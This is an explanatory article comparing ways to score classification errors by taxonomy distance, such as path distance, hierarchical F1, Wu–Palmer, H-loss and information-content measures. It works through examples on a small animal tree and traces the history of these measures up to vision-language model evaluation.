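# Scoring classification errors by taxonomy distance instead of exact match

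## Exact match, class hierarchies and near misses

Taxonomy-aware scoring grades the answers of a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, giving more credit the closer an answer lies to the right category in a hierarchy. The usual alternative, exact match, gives full marks for the right category and nothing for any other. Many subjects have such hierarchies. Biologists keep one for living things, and the Japanese Patent Office keeps one for the features of inventions. Evaluators can use them to distinguish slightly wrong answers from wildly wrong ones. Researchers have proposed ways of doing this since the late 1990s, at first mostly for text, later for photographs, and recently for AI models that answer in free text.

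### Exact match and accuracy

A classification system receives an item, such as a photograph or a news story, and returns a category, called the prediction. An evaluator tests the system on a test set, a collection of items whose correct categories somebody has already recorded. The recorded category is called the true label, or the truth. Melamed and Resnik's *Tagger Evaluation Given Hierarchical Tag Sets*, a paper on programs that tag words with their meanings, gives the usual scoring rule, under which matching the right answer exactly scores a point "and no other answer scores any points". The average score over the test set is accuracy, the share of items that the system got right. Machine-learning papers often state the same rule as the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

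Accuracy is easy to compute and explain, and two evaluators with the same test set and predictions get the same number without having to agree on which categories resemble each other. However, it depends only on how many answers are wrong, so it treats all errors alike. Suppose that classifiers A and B each label 100 photographs of sheepdogs and get 60 right. A calls the other 40 poodles, while B calls them barn owls. Both have an accuracy of 0.60, even though B mistakes dogs for birds.

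Wu, Tygert and LeCun (2017) similarly argue in *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* that confusing a sheepdog with a skyscraper should be penalized more than confusing it with a poodle. Their application was recommending places to people. Someone who asks for a Thai restaurant is better served by a Vietnamese one than by a park, but under exact match both recommendations are equally wrong.

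Exact match loses more information as accuracy falls, and accuracy tends to fall as the categories become finer and more numerous. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) tested image classifiers on increasing numbers of categories. The best accuracy was 34% with 200 categories and 6.4% with 10,184. At 6.4% accuracy, exact match gives more than 93% of the answers the same score of zero.

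The models are far stronger now, but the same thing happens on hard enough categories. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, tested 18 openly available vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Accuracy was 0.72 when the question asked for an organism's phylum, the broadest rank in the test, and 0.12 when it asked for the scientific name. In their example of the trouble with exact match, a model shown a photograph of a warbler scores zero for answering "Turdidae", the thrush family, and also scores zero for answering "Fungi".

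### Taxonomies and ontologies

A taxonomy arranges categories by the relation "is a kind of" and gives every category except the top one a single parent. In *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) set out three conditions for this relation. No category is a kind of itself. If sheepdogs are a kind of dog, then dogs are not a kind of sheepdog. The relation also carries upwards, so if sheepdogs are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of mammal, then sheepdogs are a kind of mammal. Anything in a category therefore also belongs to every category above it, so a photograph of a sheepdog is also a photograph of a dog, a mammal and an animal.

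Here is a small taxonomy of fifteen categories:

```
Animal
├── Mammal
│   ├── Dog
│   │   ├── sheepdog
│   │   └── poodle
│   └── Cat
│       ├── Siamese
│       └── Persian
└── Bird
    ├── Owl
    │   ├── barn owl
    │   └── snowy owl
    └── Songbird
        ├── robin
        └── wren
```

Each category is a node of the tree. Animal, the most general, is the root. The eight categories with nothing below them are the leaves, and the nodes in between, together with the root, are internal nodes. The depth of a node is the number of steps from the root down to it, so Animal has depth 0, Mammal 1, Dog 2 and sheepdog 3. (Some formulas count nodes instead of steps, which makes every depth larger by one.)

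The ancestors of a node are the categories on the path from it up to the root. For sheepdog, these are Dog, Mammal and Animal. Measures that count how many ancestors two categories share treat each node as one of its own ancestors, so sheepdog has four. The descendants of a node are the categories below it. For Mammal, these are Dog, Cat and their four breeds.

Most of the graded measures use the lowest common ancestor of two categories, which is the most specific category that contains both. For sheepdog and poodle it is Dog, for sheepdog and Siamese it is Mammal, and for sheepdog and barn owl it is Animal, which contains everything in the tree. When one category is an ancestor of the other, it is also their lowest common ancestor, so for sheepdog and Dog it is Dog.

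The example tree is more regular than most real hierarchies. All its leaves are at the same depth, and every internal node has two children. WordNet, a database of English concepts that supplies the hierarchy for the ImageNet collection of photographs, has branches of very uneven length.

Some hierarchies are not trees. *Cost Sensitive Evaluation Measures for F-term Patent Classification* (Li, Bontcheva and Cunningham, 2007) uses "ontology" to mean a graph of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. A category in such a graph may have several parents. For example, an ontology of animals could place sheepdog under both Dog and a category for working animals. There would then be two routes from sheepdog up to Animal, and defining a single distance between two categories would need a further rule.

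### Kinds of error

Let the truth be "sheepdog", and consider six answers that a system might give. All six score zero under exact match.

| Answer | Lowest common ancestor with sheepdog | True of a sheepdog? | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| poodle | Dog | no | sibling |
| dog | Dog | yes | under-specialised |
| mammal | Mammal | yes | under-specialised |
| Siamese | Mammal | no | distant, but still a mammal |
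| barn owl | Animal | no | distant |
| animal | Animal | yes | under-specialised |

A sibling error, which names another child of the true category's parent, is the clearest case of a near miss, a wrong answer close to the true category in the hierarchy. A distant error names a category in another branch, and its distance depends on how far up the two branches meet. In an example from Kosmopoulos and colleagues, classifying a progressive rock document as alternative rock is an error near the bottom of the hierarchy, while classifying a music document as food is an error near the top. They consider the error near the top more severe. This is a natural reading of the tree, but whether distance in a taxonomy tracks the harm an error does is a separate question.

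Under-specialised answers are ancestors of the true category, so they are true but vague. Exact match counts "dog" as an error when the evaluator wanted the breed, which is slightly odd because the animal is a dog. There is a case for giving such answers partial credit, but only up to a limit. "Animal" is true of every photograph that this tree could label, so if a system always answered "animal", its answers would always be true but useless.

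The table also shows that a score based only on the lowest common ancestor can give a vague answer the same mark as a false one. Poodle and dog both have Dog as their lowest common ancestor with sheepdog, but only dog is a true answer. Likewise, barn owl and animal both share only the root with sheepdog, but only animal is true. A score that treats vague answers differently from false ones needs more information than the lowest common ancestor.

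An over-specialised answer is a descendant of the true category. If the true category is "sheepdog", no answer can be over-specialised, because a leaf has no descendants. But if whoever labelled the photograph had written only "dog", then "poodle" would be over-specialised, and the label would not show whether it was right. Deng and colleagues do not penalise the answer "catamaran" for an image labelled "sailboat", though they concede in a footnote that the boat may really be a trimaran. Kosmopoulos and colleagues would instead apply a reduced penalty that depends on the distance between the two categories. The issue arises only where the true category can be an internal node. Lim, Sun and Ng (2003), in *Performance measurement framework for hierarchical text classification*, accordingly distinguish hierarchies that hold documents only in their leaves from those that hold them at every level.

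### A short history

Criticism of exact match predates the current measures. In 1997 Philip Resnik and David Yarowsky criticised its use in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word is in use. They imagined four systems interpreting the word "interest" in a sentence where it meant a share in something. One system assigned the right meaning a probability of 0.42, just below its top choice, and another assigned it zero. Both systems scored zero under exact match. Resnik and Yarowsky proposed scoring each system by the probability it assigned to the correct meaning.

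Melamed and Resnik extended this to meanings arranged in a tree by dividing a vague answer's probability evenly among everything beneath it. In the animal tree, "dog" for a sheepdog would earn 0.5, "mammal" 0.25 and "animal" 0.125. The near miss "poodle" would still earn nothing, because the scheme gives partial credit only to vague answers that include the correct one.

The idea of giving credit for near misses came from document classification. In 1999, according to Lim and colleagues, Wang, Zhou and Liew first proposed using the distance between categories to measure misclassification, but they did not build performance measures on it. In *Hierarchical text classification and evaluation*, Sun and Lim (2001) then introduced measures that took misclassified documents into account and tested them on a collection of Reuters news stories.

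Lim and colleagues (2003) argue that putting banking news in the investment section is a less serious error than putting it in the sport section, because a reader browsing near the right place may still come across it. In their distance-based version, the evaluator decides which errors count as near misses by setting an acceptable distance, counted in links of the tree. A misfiled document adds to the score if it lands nearer than that and subtracts from it if it lands farther away. With an acceptable distance of three links, a sheepdog filed under poodle (two links away) contributes +1/3, one filed under Siamese (four links) contributes −1/3, and one filed under barn owl (six links) contributes −1, the minimum.

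Dekel, Keshet and Singer (2004), in *Large Margin Hierarchical Classification*, dropped the threshold and used the number of links between the predicted and correct classes as the penalty. This measure, which they called the tree-induced error, is still used under that name. They wanted to train classifiers as well as score them, with an algorithm that might tolerate choosing a sibling of the correct class but would avoid classes from a completely different part of the tree. They tested the algorithm on web topics and speech sounds.

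Deng and colleagues applied the idea to photographs at scale. Their hierarchical cost for a wrong answer is the height in WordNet of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and true classes, where height is the length of the longest path down to a leaf. When their classifiers chose the answer with the lowest expected cost, the label for a photo of a whipsnake changed from "sundial" to "ribbon snake", which is wrong but still a kind of snake.

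The ImageNet competition, a yearly contest between image classifiers, at first reported a hierarchical error of this kind beside two versions of exact match. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong if the system's best guess doesn't match the label, and top-5 error counts it as wrong only if none of the system's five guesses does. The organisers thought top-5 fair because each image had only one label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that all three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and that the competition had used only top-5 since 2012.

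That was a reasonable ground for simplifying a contest, where the order of the entries is what matters, but we can learn little from it about how bad the remaining mistakes were. In *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues argue that the decision, together with the famous deep-learning results that followed, which were reported as flat top-1 and top-5 scores, led the field to neglect hierarchical measures for years. They re-evaluated well-known networks and found that newer ones made far fewer mistakes, but that the mistakes were about as severe as before.

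Graded scoring has since come back into wider use, partly because models now produce different kinds of output. A conventional classifier picks from a fixed list, usually the leaves of the taxonomy, so it cannot give a vague answer, whereas a vision-language model can write anything. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that is shown a Norway spruce and replies "I see a conifer". An evaluator must first find the taxonomy node that the reply refers to, then decide how much credit to give a correct but unspecific answer.

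The older measures can be used for this with little change. In *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) describe hierarchical precision and recall as widely used. These measures compare the ancestors of the predicted class with those of the true class. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them together with Dekel's tree-induced error and separate "sibling" and "cousin" accuracies, which record whether the predicted and true classes share an ancestor at a given level. Rayeed and colleagues report a graded score alongside exact match for each of their biological tasks, so readers can see both how often a model was right and how far off it was.

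## Measuring closeness by path length and shared ancestors

Most graded scores count either the steps between the predicted and true categories or the categories that lie above both. In a tree these counts are closely related, and a few measures with different names give the same number. The example tree is small enough to check this by hand. The true category is again "sheepdog", and the predictions to score are "dog", "poodle", "mammal", "Siamese", "animal" and "barn owl".

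### Path distance and ancestor height

Path distance is Dekel's tree-induced error, the number of links between the two categories. In a tree the path climbs from the true category to the lowest common ancestor and then descends to the predicted one. A vague answer needs no descent, so "dog" is at distance 1, "mammal" at 2 and "animal" at 3. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) writes the same quantity in terms of depths:

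```
path distance = depth(predicted) + depth(true) − 2 × depth(lowest common ancestor)
```

The subtraction removes the path from the root to the common ancestor, which both depths include. For "Siamese" the result is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. Depths can start at 0 or 1 without changing the result, because the added 1s cancel.

Deng and colleagues used ancestor height as the cost, which is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true class and the answer. It is 1 if that ancestor is Dog, 2 if it is Mammal and 3 if it is Animal. If all the leaves are equally deep and the answer is a leaf, the climb to the ancestor and the descent from it have the same length, so path distance is exactly twice the ancestor height. An evaluator can use either measure to score an ordinary classifier on such a tree.

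The two measures differ on vague answers. If the correct label is "sheepdog", ancestor height gives "dog" and "poodle" the same penalty, while path length gives "dog" a smaller one. Ancestor height also depends on parts of the tree unrelated to the error. If somebody split Persian cats into two varieties, the longest path down from Mammal would grow from 2 links to 3. This would increase the penalty for calling a sheepdog a Siamese, even though the path between those two categories would still be 4 links long.

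### Hierarchical precision, recall and F1

The best-known alternative to path distance came from genetics. In 2005 Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili, in *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, sorted biomedical articles into the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of terms for what genes do. They objected that path distance does not account for depth. Confusing two siblings gives a distance of 2 whether they are at the top of the hierarchy or ten levels down, though the deep error seems far less harmful. In the example tree, predicting "bird" for a photograph labelled "mammal" gets the same penalty as predicting "poodle" for a sheepdog.

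They wanted a measure with three properties:

- A partly correct answer gets some credit.
- A correct step further down the tree raises the score, and an incorrect step lowers it.
- An error near the top costs more than the same kind of error near the bottom.

Path distance on a tree has the first two properties. "Dog" is closer than "mammal", and "Siamese" is further than "mammal". It lacks the last property.

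Their solution replaces each category with a set that contains the category and all its ancestors. The label "sheepdog" becomes {Animal, Mammal, Dog, sheepdog}, and the answer "Siamese" becomes {Animal, Mammal, Cat, Siamese}. Precision and recall then compare the two sets in the ordinary way:

```
precision = shared ancestors / ancestors of the predicted category
recall    = shared ancestors / ancestors of the true category
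F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

"Siamese" shares two of its four ancestors with the truth, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. "Mammal" has only two ancestors and shares both, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. (Kiritchenko and colleagues leave the root out of the sets. The numbers here count it, and the difference matters enough to need its own discussion below.)

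Precision is 1 exactly when the answer is true of the item, because every category on the answer's path is then also on the true path. Recall is the share of the true path that the answer covers, so among true answers it measures how specific they are. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use both measures this way for vision-language models. When a model calls a train "a mode of transport", precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.75. When it mistakes Stirling Castle for the Château de Ranrouët, both are 0.83, because each castle's path has six categories and the two paths share five.

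Snæbjarnarson and colleagues add that precision cannot be lower than recall if the truth is a leaf. That is correct in the example tree, where no answer can be deeper than the truth, but not in general. Suppose the tree had one more leaf, "sponge", directly under Animal, and a system classified a sponge as a sheepdog. The two categories share only Animal, so precision would be 1/4 and recall 1/2. In an uneven tree, low precision can therefore partly reflect how finely the wrong answer's branch is divided.

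Kiritchenko and colleagues tested their measure on articles about yeast genes. One collection had 1,025 categories for biological processes, arranged in 12 levels. An ordinary learning algorithm reached an F1 of 15.06 out of 100, while a version that also trained on every ancestor of each label reached 59.31. This gap needs careful interpretation because the second system trained on the same expanded labels that the measure uses for scoring. The researchers also note that the measure favours high-level categories, which have the most training examples.

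### Wu–Palmer similarity

Wu–Palmer similarity comes from machine translation. Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed it in 1994, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, for choosing Chinese verbs that match the meaning of English ones. It divides twice the depth of the lowest common ancestor by the sum of the depths of the two categories:

```
Wu–Palmer = 2 × depth(lowest common ancestor) / (depth(predicted) + depth(true))
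```

The starting point for depth does matter here. *Ontology-Based Quality Evaluation of Value Generalization Hierarchies for Data Anonymization* (2015) counts links, so the root has depth 0. It places "car" two links below the root and "compact car" one link further, which gives a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. "Dog" for a sheepdog involves the same depths, so it also scores 0.8. Counting nodes instead, so that the root has depth 1, raises both scores to 6/7, or 0.86.

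The hierarchical F1 of "dog" is also 0.86, because Wu–Palmer similarity equals hierarchical F1 when the root has depth 1. A node's depth is then the number of its ancestors, including itself, and the depth of two nodes' lowest common ancestor is the number of ancestors they share. Both measures are therefore twice the number of shared ancestors divided by the sum of the two nodes' ancestor counts. If the root has depth 0, Wu–Palmer similarity equals the F1 that leaves out the root.

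Wu–Palmer similarity equals hierarchical F1 for a single prediction and its true label, but not always for a whole test set, because F1 can be averaged in several ways. Suppose a system labels two sheepdogs "animal" and "barn owl". The mean of the two F1 scores, which is also the mean Wu–Palmer similarity, is about 0.33. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues average precision and recall over the items before combining them, which gives 0.36. Kiritchenko and colleagues add up all the shared, predicted and true ancestors before dividing, which gives 0.31. If a paper reports "hierarchical F1" without specifying the average, readers can't be sure how the number was calculated.

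### The six answers side by side

| Answer | Path distance | Ancestor height | Precision | Recall | F1 = Wu–Palmer, root counted | F1 = Wu–Palmer, root left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sheepdog (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| poodle | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| mammal | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
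| Siamese | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| barn owl | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

"Poodle" and "mammal" are both at path distance 2 from the correct label, though "poodle" is false and "mammal" is true but vague. "Mammal" has higher precision (1.00 against 0.75), and "poodle" has higher recall (0.75 against 0.50). F1, which combines the two, is higher for the false answer (0.75 against 0.67). F1 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system's errors are vague or false, so precision and recall are needed too.

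F1 ranks "poodle" above "mammal" because it adjusts path distance for depth. If two categories are d links apart and share c ancestors, F1 is 2c / (2c + d). "Poodle" and "mammal" are equally far from "sheepdog", but "poodle" shares three ancestors with it and "mammal" only two. The adjustment also puts "Siamese" (0.50) ahead of "animal" (0.40), whereas path distance ranks "animal" (3) ahead of "Siamese" (4).

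The adjustment also gives the score the depth property that Kiritchenko and colleagues wanted. With the root counted, predicting "bird" for a mammal scores 0.50, "cat" for a dog 0.67 and "poodle" for a sheepdog 0.75, although all three pairs are siblings at distance 2.

Most of these disagreements disappear if every answer is a leaf and all the leaves are equally deep. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and in the example tree each of them is 1 minus one eighth of the path distance. The same relation holds for averages over a test set, so a mean path distance of 2 always goes with a mean F1 of 0.75. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* reports a common-ancestor distance and Jaccard similarity (the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union) beside path distance and F1. For datasets without a suitable taxonomy, it uses four-level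 trees of root, grandparent, parent and class. On such a tree, the lowest common ancestor of a wrong class and the true one can be at only three levels, so agreement among these scores adds little evidence beyond what one of them shows.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues object to the depth adjustment because each extra node above the lowest common ancestor raises the ordinary hierarchical scores. Their replacement, the lowest-common-ancestor F1, compares the set of categories from the answer up to the common ancestor with the set from the truth up to the same ancestor. For the answer "poodle", the sets are {poodle, Dog} and {sheepdog, Dog}, so F1 is 0.50.

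They designed this mainly for items with several labels, where it can separate errors that the ordinary version scores the same. With one label in a tree, the two sets always share exactly one node, and the score reduces to 2 / (d + 2). This is path distance on a different scale, so "poodle" and "mammal" tie again at 0.50. Sibling errors also score 0.50 at any depth. They consider taking music for food worse than confusing two kinds of rock, but both errors get the same score if music and food are siblings near the top.

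Stein, Jaques and Valiati (2018), in *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings*, report a lowest-common-ancestor F1 of 0.893 for one classifier on a single-label version of a Reuters news collection. The measure adds least to path distance when each story has only one label, as it does here.

### Whether to count the root

Every item belongs to the root, so sharing it doesn't show that an answer is close. Kiritchenko and colleagues therefore leave it out, while Snæbjarnarson and colleagues include it, which gives every answer some credit. With the root included, the answer "barn owl" gets 0.25 for a sheepdog, as would any other bird species in the tree.

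Counting the root as a shared ancestor gives wrong answers more credit in shallower trees. In a plain list of categories under one root, each category's set contains only the root and the category itself, so every wrong answer has an F1 of 0.50. A system with an accuracy of 0.40 would then have a mean F1 of 0.70, even though the list has no meaningful hierarchy.

Wu and colleagues had the same problem with their score, which adds up weights for the categories that the predicted and true labels share. The root is worth 1/2, and the weight halves at each level below it. The last category counts twice so that a perfect answer totals 1. Every answer shares the root, so even the worst scores 1/2. They therefore drop the root and double the other weights. On the example tree, "poodle" then scores 0.75, "Siamese" 0.50 and "barn owl" 0.

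Leaving the root out also causes a problem, because the answer "animal" then has no ancestors. Its precision is 0/0, and the evaluator has to make up a rule for it. Its F1 is 0, the same as for "barn owl", so a true but useless answer ties with a false one. With the root counted, "animal" scores 0.40 and "barn owl" scores 0.25. Neither convention is clearly right, but a score means little unless the evaluator states which one applies. "Poodle" gets 0.75 with the root and 0.67 without it, and a reader comparing results from two papers could easily mistake that gap for a difference between systems.

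### Charging vagueness and excess detail differently

Path distance, ancestor height, Wu–Palmer similarity and F1 are all symmetric, so swapping the prediction and the truth leaves the score unchanged. Predicting "dog" for a sheepdog gives a path distance of one link and an F1 of 0.86, and so does predicting "sheepdog" for a photograph whose label is only "dog". The swap does exchange the values of precision and recall.

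But the first answer is too general and the second too specific, and an evaluator may well want to penalise one more than the other.

One way is to weight precision and recall unequally. Kiritchenko and colleagues give the general formula, with a parameter β that they set to 1 in their own experiments:

```
F(β) = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)
```

A β below 1 gives more weight to precision and raises the scores of vague answers, while a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and lowers them. β has no effect when precision and recall are equal, so in the example tree it changes only the scores of the vague answers, not those of "poodle", "Siamese" and "barn owl".

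Another way is to change the path distance. Mekala and Gupta (2018), in *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss*, an undergraduate project report, give each link two costs, one for travelling up and one for travelling down. The path runs from the truth to the prediction. Its upward part passes through true detail that the answer lacks, and its downward part passes through detail that the answer adds. This table gives the results for two settings of each method, with the root counted for F:

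| Answer | F, β = 0.5 | F, β = 2 | Distance, up 1 and down 2 | Distance, up 2 and down 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1 | 2 |
| poodle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| mammal | 0.83 | 0.56 | 2 | 4 |
| Siamese | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| animal | 0.63 | 0.29 | 3 | 6 |
| barn owl | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9 | 9 |

Both methods break the tie between "poodle" and "mammal", in whichever direction the evaluator chooses, but the evaluator has to justify a number. If a step down is penalized twice as much as a step up, "animal" scores as well as "poodle", and at any higher ratio it scores better. Few people would want a system that labels every dog "animal" to outscore one that gets the breed slightly wrong, though for some purposes a false breed may be worse than no breed.

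Mekala and Gupta assume that the penalty for a downward step just below the root is at least as large as for the upward step, and that its share of their combined penalty grows further down the tree. From these assumptions they prove a simple rule for finding the best answer. The assumptions always penalize unsupported detail at least as much as missing detail, which is a choice about what errors matter and does not follow from the tree.

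Link weights also cannot reproduce every treatment of over-specialised answers. Deng and colleagues do not penalise "catamaran" for a sailboat. Setting the weight of downward links to zero would have the same effect, but it would also give "poodle" for a sheepdog the same penalty as "dog", because the step down from Dog to poodle would add nothing. Matching their scoring requires a separate rule for answers below the true label.

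### H-loss

H-loss, short for hierarchical loss, penalizes only the first mistake on each branch. In *Incremental Algorithms for Hierarchical Classification*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006) start from the idea that once a system makes a mistake at a node, further mistakes below that node are unimportant. If it fails to put a document under sports, it should get no additional penalty for missing the subcategory soccer and, below that, the Champions League.

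It expands the prediction and the truth into their sets of ancestors, as for precision and recall, and compares the sets from the root down. It adds 1 for each node that is in only one set and ignores everything beneath that node. For the prediction "Siamese", Animal and Mammal match. Dog is missing from the prediction and Cat is wrongly present, which adds 1 each. Everything below Dog and Cat is ignored, so the total is 2.

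An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, lets each node have its own cost. In the normalised version, the root has a cost of 1 and each node's cost is divided equally among its children. In the example tree, Mammal and Bird each have a cost of 1/2, Dog and Cat 1/4, and each breed 1/8.

| Answer | Path distance | H-loss, every node costs 1 | H-loss, normalised |
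| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| poodle | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| mammal | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Siamese | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| animal | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| barn owl | 6 | 2 | 1.00 |

With equal costs, H-loss is 1 for any vague answer and 2 for any answer in the wrong branch, no matter how vague the answer is or how far away the branch lies. If the correct answer is a dog breed other than poodle, "animal" and "dog" both score 1, while "poodle" and "barn owl" both score 2. This is why Kosmopoulos and colleagues criticise H-loss for favouring systems that stop early in the hierarchy. A system that names the right breed half the time and its sibling the other half has an average H-loss of 1, and so does one that answers "animal" to everything.

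The normalised version partly fixes this, since it penalises a wrong branch near the root more than one near the leaves, and penalises "animal" four times as much as "dog". However, at every level, it still penalises stopping at a node exactly half as much as continuing to a wrong child. "Poodle" and "mammal" are tied again, as they were under path distance, and now "Siamese" and "animal" are tied too.

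Normalising can also shrink the scores until they are hard to compare. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested six systems on medical abstracts with 94 categories. About a quarter of the categories had no parent, so a mistake at the top level added only about 0.04 to the loss. Under exact match, the systems got between 76% and 90% of their answers wrong, but their normalised H-losses all lay between 0.044 and 0.058.

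## Whether taxonomy distance measures how bad an error is

Counting links shows how far apart two categories lie in a taxonomy. To conclude from the count that one error is worse than another, an evaluator needs three assumptions:

- Every link covers the same amount of difference, so the count means something.
- Categories that lie close together in the taxonomy are alike.
- Mistaking a thing for something similar does less harm than mistaking it for something dissimilar.

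All three assumptions have counterexamples. Rescaling the links largely fixes the first, but no rescaling based on the taxonomy alone can fix the third, because harm depends on how someone uses the answer.

### Whether every link covers the same difference

Adding a category to a taxonomy can change an error's score even when the animals and the answers stay the same. Suppose a zoologist adds Carnivore to the example tree, between Mammal and its two children, Dog and Cat. Every mammal in the tree is a carnivore, so Carnivore and Mammal contain the same photographs. But the path from sheepdog to barn owl grows from 6 links to 7, and "Mammal" moves from 2 links away from sheepdog to 3, so it no longer ties with "poodle". With the root counted, the hierarchical F1 of "Siamese" rises from 0.50 to 0.60 because it now shares an extra ancestor with sheepdog.

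Real taxonomies contain many such accidents. In *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, Resnik points out that a single link in WordNet joins "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", and another joins "phytoplankton" to "living thing". Dekel gives two library examples in *Distribution-Calibrated Hierarchical Classification*. The Library of Congress scheme puts Asia, Africa, the Netherlands and the Balkan Peninsula at the same level under world history. The Dewey Decimal system gives every main class exactly ten subclasses, and under religion, six of them cover Christianity and one covers "other religions".

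One repair is to make links shorter as they get deeper. The weights that halve at each level in Wu and colleagues' loss do this, and so does the normalised H-loss. Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, describe an older version by Sussna, which also shortens the links of a category with few children:

```
weight in one direction = 2 − 1 / (number of links leaving the node in that direction)
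length of a link        = (weight down + weight up) / (2 × depth of the lower node)
```

In the example tree, every downward weight is 1.5 and every upward weight is 1, so a link has length 1.25 at the top, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 at the bottom. The distance from "sheepdog" is then 0.83 to "poodle", 2.08 to "Siamese" and 4.58 to "barn owl". The barn owl is 5.5 times as far away as the poodle, compared with 3 times under plain path distance. This fits the intuition that errors near the top of the tree are worse.

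However, Sussna's lengths still depend on which layers an editor includes. Adding Carnivore lengthens the path to barn owl by only 4%, compared with 17% under plain path distance. But it also pushes the two dog breeds one level deeper, which cuts the distance between them from 0.83 to 0.63, even though that part of the tree hasn't changed.

Li and colleagues use a longer list of requirements, taken from research on word meanings. Closeness should depend on path length and be greater in deep regions and in dense ones, where categories have many children. It should not depend on the size of the whole hierarchy. Path distance meets only the first requirement. Their replacement, BDM, compares the depth of the common ancestor with the lengths of the two paths down from it. It divides each length by the average length of the relevant branches, and shortens the two paths further in dense regions.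 When they rescored all 43 entries in a patent classification contest with BDM, some entries changed rank, including top ones in some cases, but many did not.

### Information content

A different repair uses how common each category is instead of the number of links. Let P(c) be the probability that an item belongs to category c or to anything below it. The information content of c, IC(c), is minus the logarithm of P(c). The root contains everything, so its probability is 1 and its information content is 0. Rare categories have high information content, since learning that an animal is a Siamese cat rules out more than learning that it is a mammal.

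Three measures use this quantity, all originally for comparing word meanings:

```
IC(c)                  = −log2 P(c)
Resnik similarity      = IC(lowest common ancestor)
Lin similarity         = 2 × IC(lowest common ancestor) / (IC(predicted) + IC(true))
Jiang–Conrath distance = IC(predicted) + IC(true) − 2 × IC(lowest common ancestor)
```

Resnik's 1995 measure, the simplest, rates two concepts as more similar when the most specific category containing both is more informative. Like ancestor height, the score depends only on that category, so "dog" and "poodle" get the same score as answers for a sheepdog.

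Jiang and Conrath's *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* uses the links again, giving each link between a child and its parent a length of −log P(child | parent). This is the information content of the child minus that of the parent. If nearly everything in the parent category is also in the child, the length is close to zero. When the lengths along a path are added up, the terms for the categories between each endpoint and their lowest common ancestor cancel, which leaves the formula above.

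Lin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, starts from assumptions about similarity in general. Two identical things have a similarity of 1, and two things with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. If two things can be compared from independent points of view, their overall similarity is the average of the similarities from each, weighted by how much information each involves. From these and a few further assumptions, he proves that similarity must be the information in what two things share divided by the information in a full description of both. He notes that Wu–Palmer similarity is a special case of his measure, in which every child has the same probability given its parent.

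The example tree meets that condition if its eight breeds and species are equally common. Sheepdog then has probability 1/8, Dog 1/4, Mammal 1/2 and Animal 1, so their information contents are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same as their depths. Lin similarity therefore equals Wu–Palmer similarity with the root at depth 0, and Jiang–Conrath distance equals path distance. The first three columns of the table give these values. The last three assume that 90% of the items are dogs, split equally between sheepdogs and poodles, and that the other six leaves share the remaining 10% equally.

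| Answer for a sheepdog | Resnik, equal leaves | Lin, equal leaves | Jiang–Conrath, equal leaves | Resnik, 90% dogs | Lin, 90% dogs | Jiang–Conrath, 90% dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sheepdog (correct) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| dog | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| poodle | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| mammal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
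| Siamese | 1.00 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 6.86 |
| animal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| barn owl | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.06 |

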